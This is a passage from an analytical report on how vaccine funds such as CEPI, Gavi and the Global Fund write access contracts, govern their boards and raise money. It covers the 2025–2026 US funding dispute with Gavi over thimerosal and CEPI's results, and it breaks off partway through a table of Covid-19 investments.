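The pandemic tested this flexible approach. Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* how CEPI signed contracts in two steps. The first got money to a developer quickly and left most of the access terms for later. The second involved much more money and set detailed terms, including milestones, a joint monitoring committee and a public health licence, which let CEPI transfer the work to another company if the developer broke its commitments.

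As a general principle, developers had to offer the doses made with CEPI's money first to COVAX, the scheme through which CEPI, Gavi, WHO and UNICEF supplied Covid-19 vaccines. The other terms varied:

| Company | Main access terms |
|---|---|
| Moderna | Follow CEPI's access policy; negotiate an access plan in good faith if CEPI provided more funding |
| AstraZeneca | Charge a non-profit price during the pandemic and give priority to lower-income countries; CEPI may audit the price calculation |
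| Novavax and Clover | Detailed second-step terms, including the public health licence |
| CureVac | Charge no more than the lowest price paid by a similar buyer in a country with similar income |
| SK bioscience, Zerun and Gritstone | Negotiate a price with Gavi, based on production cost plus a percentage |
| Dynavax (vaccine ingredient) | Charge poorer countries less; repay CEPI's interest-free loan from sales |

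Moderna's contract secured the least on access. CEPI gave the company nearly $1 million in January 2020, before most other funders had acted, but the two never signed a second contract, so Moderna never had to agree to an access plan. Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI*, which MSF and two other groups also signed, argues that CEPI could have won better access for poorer countries if it had used its early leverage. Some people at CEPI told the external reviewers that the first contracts had to support any promising vaccine as fast as possible, while others thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions.

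Moderna could probably have managed without CEPI's $1 million if CEPI had insisted on a fixed price. But a company with an unproven vaccine might well accept a small obligation that applies only if the vaccine works, such as offering COVAX a share of its first doses. CEPI would have had to ask for this in January, because it had little to bargain with once governments were offering far more money.

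AstraZeneca's contract is the best evidence that access terms can work. By November 2021 the company and its partners had supplied two billion doses, about two thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries. CEPI's terms weren't the only reason, because the University of Oxford, which invented the vaccine, had also insisted on a non-profit price. Only about 9% of the doses had gone through COVAX. Public Citizen describes both AstraZeneca and Moderna as free to put rich countries first. AstraZeneca's totals don't support this, although they don't show who received the earliest doses.

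Even a well-written contract did not bind governments. By March 2021 the United States had bought more than a billion doses for its own population, and other governments restricted exports or made their own deals with manufacturers. CEPI could not overrule a government that controlled the factory. Halabi and colleagues suggest three-way agreements between CEPI, a developer and the government concerned, so that all three know beforehand what happens to the doses in an emergency. Such an agreement would commit the government itself, though the government might still break it.

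CEPI got its best access terms from universities and small, new companies. Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi had more to gain from governments, which offered larger sums with fewer conditions. The vaccines covered by CEPI's best terms mostly arrived late or not at all. Only one of the vaccines under the detailed second-step contracts had received WHO's emergency listing by April 2022, and COVAX could not distribute a vaccine without it. CEPI later observed that the first safe and effective products attract most of the demand, while later ones struggle.

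The external reviewers also found weaknesses in the contracts. Some clauses promised vaccines "regardless of ability to pay", while others promised that the company would suffer no financial loss. The rules for settling disputes varied, and CEPI needed clearer rights to know about a developer's deals with third parties. Some joint monitoring committees consisted of one person from CEPI and one from the company, and the meetings dealt mostly with operations. The reviewers recommended that each committee include someone from CEPI specifically responsible for access and discuss access at least every three months.

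These findings are fairly reliable on what the contracts said, because the reviewers read 28 of them, covering 17 partners. They are less reliable on how companies behaved, because CEPI commissioned the review and arranged the interviews, and all nine interviewees were its own staff or committee members.

### Continuing a project without the company

A company can drop a promising vaccine to pursue something more profitable. CEPI protects against this with a public health licence, which gives it "step-in rights" to transfer the project to another developer if the first one stops or fails to deliver.

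Large companies and owners of vaccine platforms resist these rights, as CEPI admits in its 2023 framework. A platform can serve many products, so a company may fear losing control of far more than the vaccine CEPI funded. CEPI also found that the rights were hard to use when its funding had run out and the company had carried on alone. A company that is still working on the vaccine may not have broken the contract, and CEPI has no further payments to withhold. Even with a valid licence, a new developer would need the original company's know-how and materials, which the company can be slow to hand over if it is unwilling.

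Halabi and colleagues describe no case in which CEPI used the licence to move a Covid-19 vaccine to another company. The threat of using it may have influenced negotiations, but nobody has shown that it did.

Some more recent contracts give CEPI a "first right to fund" the next stage of development, manufacturing or supply. CEPI can choose whether to use this right. Companies should find it easier to accept because they keep the project and get more money. It would help most with a small firm that has run out of funds. With a company like Moderna in 2020, CEPI would have needed enough money to compete with the US government.

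A right to a stockpile is easier to enforce than a licence, because CEPI can count doses but might need an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a licence. In its early contracts, CEPI obtained the right to order a reserve of vaccine doses, typically 100,000 to 200,000, after a successful phase 2 trial. These could be used in a phase 3 trial or, if local regulators agreed, given to people in an outbreak. But a reserve of that size would not last long in a large epidemic, and somebody has to pay to replace it.

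### How much of a contract to publish

CEPI publishes short summaries of the access terms but keeps the full contracts confidential. Its *Transparency and Confidentiality Policy 2.0* (2023) lets it withhold anything it exchanges with another party under a "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", which could cover most of a commercial contract. CEPI argues that important partners would refuse to work with it if it disclosed sensitive business information.

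In December 2023, campaign groups asked CEPI to publish its terms on pricing, supply and technology transfer, according to *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements* (Green, 2023). They had compared the announcements of several recent deals. Those with Oxford and the biotechnology company Emervax mentioned technology transfer, while those with Moderna and BioNTech did not. BioNTech's announcement promised affordable prices for lower-income countries without explaining who would set or check them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contracts contain more than the announcements.

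CEPI acknowledges in its 2023 framework that countries and COVAX could have negotiated much better during the pandemic if they had known which vaccines companies were selling, where and in what quantities. A buyer who doesn't know what others have ordered cannot judge whether a promised delivery date is realistic. A fund could publish this kind of information without revealing how a company makes its vaccine.

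The external review was a compromise that let reviewers see the contracts but gave the public only their conclusions. It worked reasonably well, revealing the uneven dispute clauses and weak monitoring, which would not have been obvious from a one-paragraph summary. But the review appeared in April 2022, too late to improve the contracts that mattered most. The 2023 framework recommends similar reviews for each of CEPI's priority diseases. A fund could schedule such reviews while its contracts are still running, so that it learns from them in time.

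### Company people on the board

Vaccine makers on Gavi's board can explain what their factories can produce and how long expanding them would take. They can also learn what Gavi plans to buy. *Global programs struggle*, in Pharmaceutical Executive, reports that the charity Save the Children, in an evaluation with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, raised concerns about these seats and criticised the pressure on countries to choose vaccines quickly, based on what suppliers had to offer. The charity listed these as separate problems, so it did not show that the board seats had caused the pressure.

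The manufacturers have only two of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, so they cannot decide much by themselves. An independent majority is meant to provide further protection, but it has not settled the argument about company influence at CEPI. CEPI's interim board, which included four members from vaccine companies, approved the strict access policy, and the permanent board replaced that policy despite having an independent majority. Independent members of CEPI's board may still sympathise with grantees or work for one. Gavi's stricter definition of independence rules out such employment.

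In 2019, MSF complained that Rajeev Venkayya, the Takeda executive among CEPI's independent members, was chairing the committee seeking a replacement for MSF's president on the board. Katy Athersuch of MSF asked whether anyone would let MSF choose the industry representative. CEPI replied that Venkayya shared the work with four other people, including a German official and a member from the Gates Foundation. That gave some protection, but CEPI could have avoided the complaint by asking one of the other four to lead the search.

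Declarations of interest at least make such connections visible. Gavi's board papers (Gavi, 2026) include members' declarations, and the chair, Helen Clark, lists about a dozen outside roles. Gavi's policy requires members to report a new interest when they learn of it rather than wait for the next annual form. This matters because people change jobs, as David Reddy did when he became head of the drug industry's trade body while on CEPI's board. He had earlier served on CEPI's Equitable Access Committee. The Global Fund's members disclosed more conflicts after it opened an ethics office in 2016, which shows that reporting improved but not that the board made better decisions.

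CEPI's Articles require board members to avoid conflicts of interest and to declare an interest in any proposed transaction, but they leave the handling of conflicts to a separate policy that the board can change. The board can also authorise a member to take part despite a conflict. A fund that wants a firm rule that members with a conflict leave the discussion and do not vote would do better to put that rule in its constitution.

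Recusal also changes the balance of votes. If two of CEPI's eight independent members recuse themselves and everyone else attends, ten people vote and a proposal needs six votes. The six remaining independent members can pass it on their own only if they all agree, unless the chair is among them and uses the casting vote to break a tie. The four investor members need two allies instead of three. If many independent members come from industry, recusals can therefore give the contributors control when the board is deciding on a large contract.

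Recusal works best when a decision affects one company, such as a grant to a member's employer, and less well for general rules. The 2018 access policy affected every company that might apply to CEPI, so a strict recusal rule would have excluded anyone employed in the industry, and perhaps also university researchers who hoped for a grant. A fund can let such people give evidence and answer questions, then ask them to leave before the vote.

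Closed sessions help only if they exclude people with a conflict of interest. CEPI's board can exclude its non-voting members from confidential discussions, but a voting member from industry would stay unless a conflict rule applied. Before its July 2026 meeting, Gavi scheduled a closed session for board members and their alternates, which excluded observers but not the vaccine makers' representatives, who are board members. Gavi's Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee is a better model for discussing prices and purchases, provided that nobody on it works for a company that sells vaccines.

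## Keeping contributors paying, and what they can demand by withholding money

A pooled fund depends on contributors who may stop paying. CEPI, Gavi and the Global Fund have all raised less than they sought for their current periods, and for about a year the United States withheld its money from Gavi while it demanded changes to the vaccines Gavi buys. The funds use long agreements, bonds and matching rules to keep their income steady, but these work best with governments that already want to give.

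### From the investment case to the payment

A fundraising round begins with an investment case, in which the fund states how much it needs and what the money would buy. Gavi (2024) published its case for 2026–2030 a year before its pledging summit. Its annexes estimate how much vaccine each country will want and list the money Gavi could already count on. In June 2024 the board approved a target of $11.9 billion.

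Governments then announce their pledges, often at a summit. Representatives of 55 donor and recipient countries attended Gavi's summit in June 2025, where the Gates Foundation pledged $1.6 billion and the European Commission €360 million, according to Gavi's *World leaders recommit to immunisation amid global funding shortfall*. A summit gives every government the same deadline and an audience, but some still come without an amount to pledge. Ravelo (2022) reported in *Global Fund pledge* that Britain pledged nothing at the Global Fund's event in September 2022 and promised an announcement "in coming weeks".

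The timing of a pledge may also affect what it pays for. In 2022 the Global Fund asked for pledges by the end of October, because its board would set the total for country grants in mid-November. Money that governments promised after that could still pay for extra programmes but would not increase the main grants.

Turning a pledge into a signed agreement can take a year or more, since some governments have to wait for an election or a parliamentary vote. In December 2025, half a year after the summit, Gavi was still waiting for final confirmation of $887 million. By July 2026 this had fallen to $323 million. A paper for that month's board meeting put the signed agreements at only $2.7 billion, about 35% of the total. Gavi's slides for the same meeting give 63%, so donors probably signed for another $2.2 billion after staff wrote the paper.

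Contributors pay after they pledge, usually in instalments. Gavi's *Financial update, including forecast* (2026) warned that up to $500 million might arrive later than planned, mostly in the early years. Exchange rates could add or remove another $75 million, because many governments pledge in their own currencies.

### Targets and results

| Round | Sought | Raised | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
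| CEPI, 2022–2026 | $3.5 billion | about $2.1 billion | 60% |
| CEPI, 2027–2031, by September 2026 | $3.6 billion | about $1.3 billion | 37% |
| Gavi, 2026–2030 | $11.9 billion | over $9 billion | 76% |
| Global Fund, seventh replenishment, at the 2022 event | $18 billion | $14.25 billion | 79% |
| Global Fund, eighth replenishment, by February 2026 | $18 billion | $12.64 billion | 70% |

Norway's pledge of a billion kroner ($106 million) and Britain's of up to £100 million ($134 million) account for all of the $240 million that CEPI announced in September, so Ethiopia's pledge apparently came without an amount. If these pledges count towards the $2.5 billion that CEPI was seeking when it announced the plan, it still needs about $2.26 billion. It has little time to raise the rest before its next period starts in January 2027.

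Much of Gavi's money isn't new, though its result looks better than CEPI's. For its reduced plan of $10 billion, Gavi expected $7.4 billion from new contributions and new bond commitments. But $1.6 billion of that was left over from Covid-19 vaccines, and donors allowed Gavi to use it for other work. That leaves about $5.8 billion in new money, less than half of what Gavi originally sought for the period. Gavi could also draw on interest and investment income ($684 million), a reserve kept in case it had to close ($776 million) and a surplus from the previous period ($242 million). These sources are legitimate, but Gavi can use the reserve and the leftovers only once, so the next round will be harder unless governments give more.

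Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Malta, Morocco and Singapore pledged to Gavi's core programmes for the first time, and three countries that receive its support (the Central African Republic, Rwanda and Uganda) also pledged. In practice, the large donors still decide whether a round succeeds, even though a longer list of donors makes a fund look less dependent on any one of them. The United States alone pledged $1.58 billion in 2024.

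### What the funds cut

The Global Fund allocated $13.1 billion to countries for 2023–2025, then cut this by $1.43 billion, or 11%, because it was unsure what donors would pay, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*. For 2026–2028 it allocated $10.78 billion, 18% less than the original 2023–2025 allocation.

Cutting a grant midway does more damage than awarding a smaller one. By then a health ministry has hired nurses and ordered drugs, and it has to choose which commitments to break. If the Fund had allocated $11.67 billion from the start, countries would have received the same total and could have planned for it.

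Gavi made its main cut before the 2026–2030 period began, when its board reduced the plan in July 2025 to fit the money available (minutes in Gavi, 2025). Gavi also separates expected income from income it considers secure enough to spend. In July 2026, it expected $10.2 billion for the period, but only $9.3 billion met its test for "qualifying resources". Its staff may commit no more than that, so Gavi will not have promised anyone the remaining $0.9 billion if it never arrives.

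This caution can delay vaccination programmes. In May 2025, a month before the summit, Gavi stopped processing applications for new routine vaccines and preventive campaigns beyond that year because it did not know how much it would raise. More than a year later, 42 of these applications were eligible for release, according to Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026). Countries had also asked for up to $880 million more for vaccines than their budgets allowed. After checking population figures and other assumptions, staff accepted $333 million of additional need, but Gavi had only $222 million to cover it. Most of the $111 million shortfall falls in 2029 and 2030, so Gavi still has time to find the money.

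Despite the smaller plan, Gavi still aims to reach 500 million children and prevent 8 to 9 million deaths (Gavi, 2026). Perhaps a leaner organisation can do this with nearly $2 billion less than it asked for, but then donors may wonder whether it needed the larger sum. Otherwise, the targets are too optimistic. A fund that wants people to believe its next investment case would do better to say which results it gave up.

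The effects of CEPI's shortfall are harder to see, because a research fund can respond by opening fewer calls for proposals or dropping vaccine candidates at a stage review. No country loses a drug it was already receiving. The harm appears years later, when an outbreak comes and nobody has a vaccine ready to test, and by then it is difficult to trace the lack of a vaccine to a particular missing contribution.

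### Agreements longer than a budget

The simplest way to keep income steady is to have contributors commit for several years at a time. Norway, for example, committed 1.6 billion kroner to CEPI for 2017–2025, a span that included all of CEPI's first period and most of its second. A fund with such an agreement can promise a vaccine developer money for a later trial without going back to the government first.

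Many governments can't or won't commit for that long. The European Commission's first pledge for Gavi's current period was €260 million for 2026 and 2027 only because, Gavi explained, the European Union's seven-year budget ends in 2027. Gavi's staff say some other donors have also committed for less than the full five years, and hope to persuade them to extend their commitments before the mid-period review. In the United States, Congress votes the money each year, so a president's five-year pledge is a statement of intent, and later budgets may fall short of it.

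CEPI contributors keep their vote only as long as their agreement lasts, which gives them a further reason to sign. This helps with a government that values its vote, but does little to keep one that is leaving anyway.

### Vaccine bonds and Norway's early money for CEPI

Gavi can also spend money before governments pay it, through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm). A government signs a binding commitment to pay IFFIm over a number of years. IFFIm borrows against that commitment by selling "vaccine bonds" to investors, passes the cash to a health programme, and repays the investors with the government's later payments. The World Bank manages the borrowing. Governments made $566 million of new IFFIm commitments for Gavi's current period.

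Norway proposed using the same method for CEPI in 2018. The last 600 million kroner of its pledge (about $77 million) was due in 2022–2025, but CEPI expected to need all its pledges sooner. Gavi's *IFFIm and CEPI* (2018) sets out a plan to bring this money forward to 2019. IFFIm would raise the cash and send it to CEPI through Gavi. Norway would then pay the pledged money to IFFIm instead of CEPI.

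Because IFFIm could fund only Gavi programmes, the plan required CEPI to apply to Gavi for a grant, and a specially appointed group would review the application. CEPI, Gavi and Norway would sign a joint agreement, and CEPI would report to the boards of Gavi and IFFIm twice a year. Gavi would have no say in which vaccines CEPI chose. Gavi's staff consulted Swiss lawyers on whether this was within Gavi's mandate, and asked the board to note that the arrangement set no precedent for funding research. Gavi and IFFIm also stood to gain, because another commitment from a government with an excellent credit rating would strengthen IFFIm's position with lenders.

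Under the plan, IFFIm would deduct the cost of borrowing from what it raised. Suppose Norway's 600 million kroner was due in four equal payments from 2022 to 2025. At an interest rate of 2%, investors would lend about 549 million against these payments in 2019. At 5% they would lend about 482 million, and CEPI would lose about a fifth of the pledge to interest.

Even the higher rate could be a good bargain for a research fund. The scientists who ranked CEPI's first proposals discounted later results by 22% a year. At that rate, if each year's delay in funding delays results by a year, Norway's four payments on their original dates would have been worth only about 250 million kroner to CEPI in 2019. That discount is unusually steep, but a vaccine is worth far more before an epidemic than after it.

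Bonds bring in money sooner without increasing the total. A fund that spends a contributor's 2025 payment in 2019 will have nothing from that contributor in 2025 unless it gets a new pledge. The method also requires a government with good credit that is willing to make a binding commitment, which rules out many of the governments whose payments are least reliable.

The drawback for contributors is that they lose influence. Once IFFIm has borrowed against a government's commitment and the fund has spent the cash, the government can't withhold payments to win an argument with the fund without defaulting on money that IFFIm needs to repay investors. This is good for the fund's independence, but it may be one reason a government that wants to be free to change its contribution would rather pay year by year.

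Gavi has a more modest tool for late payments, a credit facility at the European Investment Bank (the EU's lending institution). In July 2026 the board allowed Gavi to borrow up to €500 million against donors' pledges, roughly enough to cover the $500 million that staff thought might arrive late.

### The American one-third cap

American law limits the United States to one third of the Global Fund's money. The others must therefore give two dollars for every American dollar:

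US payment = its pledge, or half of what everyone else gives, whichever is less

In 2022 the United States pledged $6 billion, exactly a third of the Fund's $18 billion target. But total pledges reached only $14.25 billion at the event, including the American money. Peter Baker of the Center for Global Development told Ravelo that the American contribution might therefore fall to $4.12 billion. Here is the calculation, together with the same calculation for the eighth replenishment:

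| Round | US pledge | Everyone else | Most the US could pay | Pledge held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh, at the 2022 event | $6 billion | $8.25 billion | $4.125 billion | $1.875 billion |
| Eighth, February 2026 | $4.6 billion | $8.04 billion | $4.02 billion | $0.58 billion |

The second row assumes that the United States still applies the cap to each round separately and counts private donations the same way as government ones. If so, the other contributors would have to contribute another $1.16 billion before the Fund could receive the whole American pledge.

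The cap gives other governments a reason to contribute. When it is holding back part of the American pledge, each additional dollar from another donor releases 50 cents of that money. Fundraisers can then tell a finance minister that $100 million will bring the Fund $150 million, a better offer than CEPI or Gavi can usually make. The cap also assures American taxpayers that the rest of the world is paying its share.

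The same arithmetic applies to cuts, so a government that reduces its contribution by $100 million can cost the Fund $150 million. Several governments have made large cuts in the eighth replenishment. The matching also stops once the United States can pay its pledge in full. If it had pledged only $3 billion for this replenishment, further contributions from others would have released no more US money.

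It is unclear how many governments have given more because of the cap. By the end of October 2022, Britain and Italy had still not announced pledges. If each had pledged 30% more than before, together they would have contributed over $2 billion, and the United States would have added half that amount. Both had domestic reasons to hesitate, and the prospect of American matching evidently did not outweigh them in time. Matching probably works better on a government that is already deciding between two amounts than on one that hasn't decided to give.

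### How much an earmark changes

Contributors who keep paying can try to direct their money through earmarks. Gavi's donors have committed over $1.7 billion to two separate funds: $1.2 billion to help manufacturers in Africa start producing vaccines, and $500 million for the first response to outbreaks. Gavi drew $50 million from the outbreak fund for the Bundibugyo response without waiting for a new appeal.

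However, money in such pots may be of little help elsewhere. Gavi has about $2 billion for programmes outside its main plan, mostly these two, and expects to spend only $0.5 billion of it by the end of 2030. The pots are meant to last beyond that date, but Gavi will be holding some $1.5 billion for restricted purposes while it looks for $111 million to meet countries' basic vaccine needs.

Gavi's staff have found a partial way around this. In July 2026 they asked the board to let $189 million from the African manufacturing pot support the main programme. Most of it, $139 million, would buy African-made doses of vaccines that Gavi already supplies. Donors would still get the market for African manufacturers that they paid for, and Gavi could spend the money it saved on other vaccines. If the manufacturers get WHO approval later than expected, some of the money may remain unspent.

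An earmark changes a fund's spending only if the fund would otherwise have spent less than the earmarked amount on that purpose. If a fund was already going to buy $900 million of vaccines, a $100 million contribution earmarked for vaccines has the same effect as unrestricted money. A $100 million contribution earmarked for something the fund had not planned to do changes its programme by the full amount.

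### Gavi and the United States, 2024 to 2026

The United States had supported Gavi since 2001 and by 2024 was paying $300 million a year. That June, then First Lady Jill Biden announced a pledge of at least $1.58 billion over five years, according to *First Lady Dr. Jill Biden announces $1.58 billion to support Gavi* (2024).

A year later the new administration stopped paying. In June 2025, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused Gavi, without providing evidence, of ignoring vaccine safety, and said it would get no more American money until it had "re-earned the public trust". The United States had been supplying about 13% of Gavi's funds, according to *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

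The argument came to centre on thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. Manufacturers add it to some multi-dose vials to kill bacteria and fungi that may get in when a health worker draws a dose. About 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain it, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal*. Decades of research have found no link between thimerosal and autism, though Kennedy and groups opposed to vaccination have claimed there is one. Rich countries mostly use single-dose vials without thimerosal, while poorer countries rely on multi-dose vials because they are cheaper and easier to distribute.

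The demand had reached Gavi's board by December 2025. According to Gavi's published minutes, one member raised concerns about thimerosal and a type of whooping cough vaccine. The member indicated that the United States would suspend its funding and Gavi's access to a credit line from an American government lender unless Gavi changed its vaccines. The chair of the board's programme committee replied that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety. At the same meeting, the board decided to make almost no new financial commitments because of "current uncertainties".

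By January 2026 the United States had lost its Gavi board seat because it had not yet pledged for the new period, a Gavi spokesperson told Devex (*US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*). The earlier $1.58 billion promise evidently no longer counted as a pledge after a new administration disowned it.

The condition became public later that month, when an American health official told Reuters that Gavi would get no new money until it had a plan for removing thimerosal and had begun to carry it out (*US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative*). This applied to $300 million already due as well as to future contributions. CIDRAP's *US pressures Gavi to phase out use of thimerosal-containing vaccines* adds that Washington wanted a detailed plan with a timeline. Gavi replied that only its board could change which vaccines it bought, and that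 scientific consensus would guide the decision.

The administration was also in dispute with Congress, where negotiators from both chambers had put money for Gavi into the 2026 budget (Devex, *US Congress backs Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, despite Trump admin cuts*). By spring the administration was withholding $600 million that Congress had approved over two years. The health department gave another reason, saying Gavi had refused to supply data and detailed accounts (CIDRAP, *RFK Jr holding up distribution of $600 million in vaccines*). In May, senators from both parties wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking him to release the money, which would expire on 30 September (CIDRAP, *US lawmakers seek answers on blocked funding for Gavi*).

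That month, Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that Gavi was moving away from vaccines with the preservative. On 2 June, Rubio told senators that President Trump had let Kennedy take a leading role on Gavi, but that the State Department had decided in May to re-engage (NTD, *Rubio Says US Going to Reengage With Global Vaccine Alliance*). The Bundibugyo outbreak was under way by then, and Gavi was part of the response.

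On 29 July, HHS and the State Department announced the release of the full $600 million in their *Joint Statement on Strengthening Vaccine Safety, Accountability, and American Leadership* (2026). They said Gavi had committed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain mercury. They also said that none of the American money could go to WHO, that the United States expected to return to Gavi's board, and that future support would depend on Gavi's performance and reforms.

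The ban on funding WHO had almost no practical effect. Gavi pays WHO for some of its work, but Gavi said that other donors' money already covered this and that American money would buy vaccines, as it had before (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*). Gavi plans to spend $6.3 billion on vaccine programmes by 2030, more than ten times the American contribution, so it can easily pay WHO without using American money. If the donors who provide most of its money imposed the same ban, Gavi would have to pay WHO from a much smaller pool.

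### Whether the money bought the policy

One interpretation is that the United States used money to get a policy it could not have won by voting, since it had one vote out of 27 and then none. In December 2025 a committee chair rejected the US argument on scientific grounds, and seven months later Gavi made a commitment in the direction the United States wanted. No new evidence against thimerosal had appeared in the meantime, but Gavi had gone more than a year without its US funding.

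Gavi says it had already chosen this course. It told Sassmannshausen that in 2023 it had begun to support two newer kinds of vaccine, a six-in-one vaccine for infants and a combined vaccine against several types of meningitis, but that a lack of money had held them back. Any further change would need the board's approval and depend on what countries wanted, what manufacturers could supply and what Gavi could afford. The claim about money is plausible, because applications for the six-in-one vaccine were among those Gavi had paused in May 2025. Kennedy did not cause that pause, which came before his announcement, but withholding $300 million a year is unlikely to have helped Gavi replace the vaccines he objected to.

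The terms of the settlement support Gavi's account more than the American one. In January the United States wanted Gavi to produce a plan with dates and start carrying it out before getting any new money. In July it released all the money in return for a promise to "work towards" a transition, and neither side published a timetable. The public announcement did not mention the whooping cough vaccine that had come up in December. The United States also had its own reasons to settle, since Congress was pressing for the money to be released and the administration's authority to spend it would have expired in September.

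But Gavi did give something up by allowing a government to present a change in its vaccines as a safety measure, although Gavi and WHO consider the old vaccines safe. The Washington Examiner's *Vaccine alliance Gavi sees $600 million in funding restored* reported that Gavi had agreed to "accelerate" the transition, a stronger commitment than Gavi itself described. Parents in countries that still use vaccines with thimerosal may reasonably ask why Gavi is replacing them. Board members had already asked in December 2025 for a strategy to counter vaccine misinformation, and this agreement makes such misinformation harder to counter.

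It is also unclear how far the board controlled the decision. Gavi's *Board papers* (2026) lists no paper on thimerosal for the board's July meeting, though members also held a closed session to decide something the agenda does not name. Gavi is right that its board can still refuse to change the vaccines, but members will vote knowing that the chief executive's staff have made a commitment and that about $300 million a year may depend on it. A fund can reduce this problem by requiring a board vote before its staff promise a contributor any policy change, even one the board would have to approve later.

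Countries that use the vaccines could bear much of the cost. Gavi now gives each country a limited vaccine budget, so a ministry required to buy a more expensive product may have to do without something else. Recipient governments have five votes on Gavi's board, but none of them was a party to the settlement.

The United States got at most part of what it wanted in the policy, but withholding money got Gavi's attention in a way that voting never had. It could withhold the money without losing much because its commitment was annual and not binding. Losing its seat did it little harm, and after thirteen months it could pay what Congress had already approved and ask for the seat back. Norway would have found it much harder to do the same with a commitment that IFFIm had already borrowed against.

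The United States may find it harder to regain its seat than its announcement implied. In December 2025 Gavi's board filled all five donor seats for 2026 with representatives of Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway and the European Commission, whose terms run until at least August 2027. Another donor would have to give up or share its seat. Nothing published by early December 2026 shows that the United States has returned to the board. Gavi's *United States*, a page on the country's contributions, lists the $600 million as provided but no American pledge for the remaining years to 2030, which leaves $980 million of the 2024 promise uncommitted.

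Gavi's board next meets on 9 and 10 December 2026. If it sets a deadline for removing thimerosal that countries have not asked for, that will be strong evidence that American money changed the policy. If countries keep choosing between the old and new vaccines based on price and supply, Gavi's claim that it had already planned the change will look much stronger.

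## What the money produced

CEPI has helped bring to market one vaccine against a disease it chose in advance, and American regulators suspended that vaccine's licence less than two years later. CEPI did better against Covid-19, when it helped pay for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, and lower-income countries received more than a billion doses. When Bundibugyo virus broke out in 2026, CEPI had experienced partners and a factory that could produce vaccine in two weeks, but nobody had yet tested a vaccine against the virus in people.

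### Results with and without the fund

CEPI's results can be compared with its aims, but contributors also need to know what would have happened if they had kept their money. Economists call this the counterfactual:

fund's contribution = result with the fund − result without it

A fund's share of the cost of a vaccine is a poor guide to its contribution. Suppose a company needs $200 million to develop a vaccine and a fund pays $20 million, or 10%. If the company would otherwise have found another backer within three months, the fund has brought the vaccine forward by up to three months. If the company would otherwise have given up, the fund can take credit for the whole vaccine.

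Nobody can observe what would have happened without a fund, but some facts help to estimate it. The fund probably made little difference if others were already paying for the same vaccine, or if the company developing it expected good sales. It probably made more of a difference if work had stopped for lack of money and resumed when the fund's money arrived.

### The diseases on CEPI's first lists

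In its first plan, for 2017–2021, CEPI promised only two vaccine candidates that had passed phase 2a for each of Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah, not licensed vaccines. In 2019 it added chikungunya and Rift Valley fever.

| Disease | Year of CEPI's call | Most advanced CEPI-backed vaccine at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | 2017 | In phase 2 since 2024 (International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, IAVI) |
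| Nipah | 2017 | In phase 2 since December 2025 (University of Oxford) |
| MERS | 2017 | In early trials of safety and immune response |
| Rift Valley fever | 2019 | In early trials, with a reserve of experimental doses |
| Chikungunya | 2019 | Licensed in the United States in November 2023, suspended there in August 2025 |

Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah will almost certainly still have no licensed vaccine at the end of 2026, because a vaccine in phase 2 at the start of a year is normally several years from a licence. CEPI also missed its own more modest target, since the leading candidates for these diseases were only about to enter phase 2 in late 2023. The scientists who scored the first proposals expected the 14 they recommended to produce about five suitable vaccines, which now looks far too optimistic.

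Covid-19 caused some of the delay by taking up laboratories, factories and CEPI's own staff. The diseases are also difficult to develop vaccines for. Nipah causes so few cases in most years that researchers could vaccinate thousands of people and still not learn whether the vaccine prevents the disease.

An unlicensed vaccine can still be useful. During the 2025 outbreak of Rift Valley fever, the Serum Institute of India produced doses of Oxford's candidate in 16 days, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). A year later it used the same technology to make Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine. Counting only licences would miss this benefit, but a fund can also cite "readiness" to excuse almost any delay.

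### The chikungunya vaccine

In 2019 CEPI promised the French company Valneva about $24 million, with support from the European Union, for the late-stage development of a chikungunya vaccine, Ixchiq. American regulators licensed it in 2023 on the evidence that it produced antibodies. Valneva had not shown in a trial that the vaccine prevented the disease.

Ixchiq contains a live, weakened form of the virus. In 2025 doctors reported serious illnesses after vaccination, mostly in older people, including a fatal case of brain inflammation. American and European regulators advised against using the vaccine in older people while they investigated. The Europeans lifted their restriction in July, but in August the US Food and Drug Administration suspended the vaccine's licence.

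Valneva's main trial, in which about 3,000 people received the vaccine, could easily have missed the problem. If a side effect occurs in one person in 10,000, there is a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) that none of 3,000 people will have it. The trial also included too few frail, elderly people to estimate their risk well. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that CEPI chose badly, but a fund should be slow to count a licence as its final result.

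CEPI's funding probably made little difference, because other chikungunya vaccines were already in human trials and travellers from rich countries offered a market. American regulators also gave Valneva a priority review voucher, which entitles its holder to a faster decision on another drug, and Valneva sold it for $103 million in 2024. The prospect of that sale might well have persuaded investors to finance the vaccine without CEPI. Bavarian Nordic's competing vaccine, Vimkunya, won an American licence in February 2025 without CEPI paying for its main trials.

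CEPI can more plausibly claim to have helped people in poorer countries. A company that sells to travellers has little reason to arrange low-cost production in Brazil or India, but CEPI's contract required Valneva to work on supplying its vaccine to the countries where the disease spreads. However, those countries now have to decide whether to use a vaccine that the United States has suspended.

### Where the Covid-19 money went

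By August 2020 CEPI was funding nine Covid-19 vaccine candidates. The table lists seven of its investments and the maximum CEPI agreed to pay for each. The amounts are rounded and come from CEPI's announcements and the companies' statements.

| Vaccine | CEPI's maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Novavax | $400 million | About 90% effective in its main American trial; WHO listing in December 2021; few doses reached COVAX |
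| Oxford–AstraZeneca | $384 million | In use from the start of 2021; two billion doses supplied by that November |
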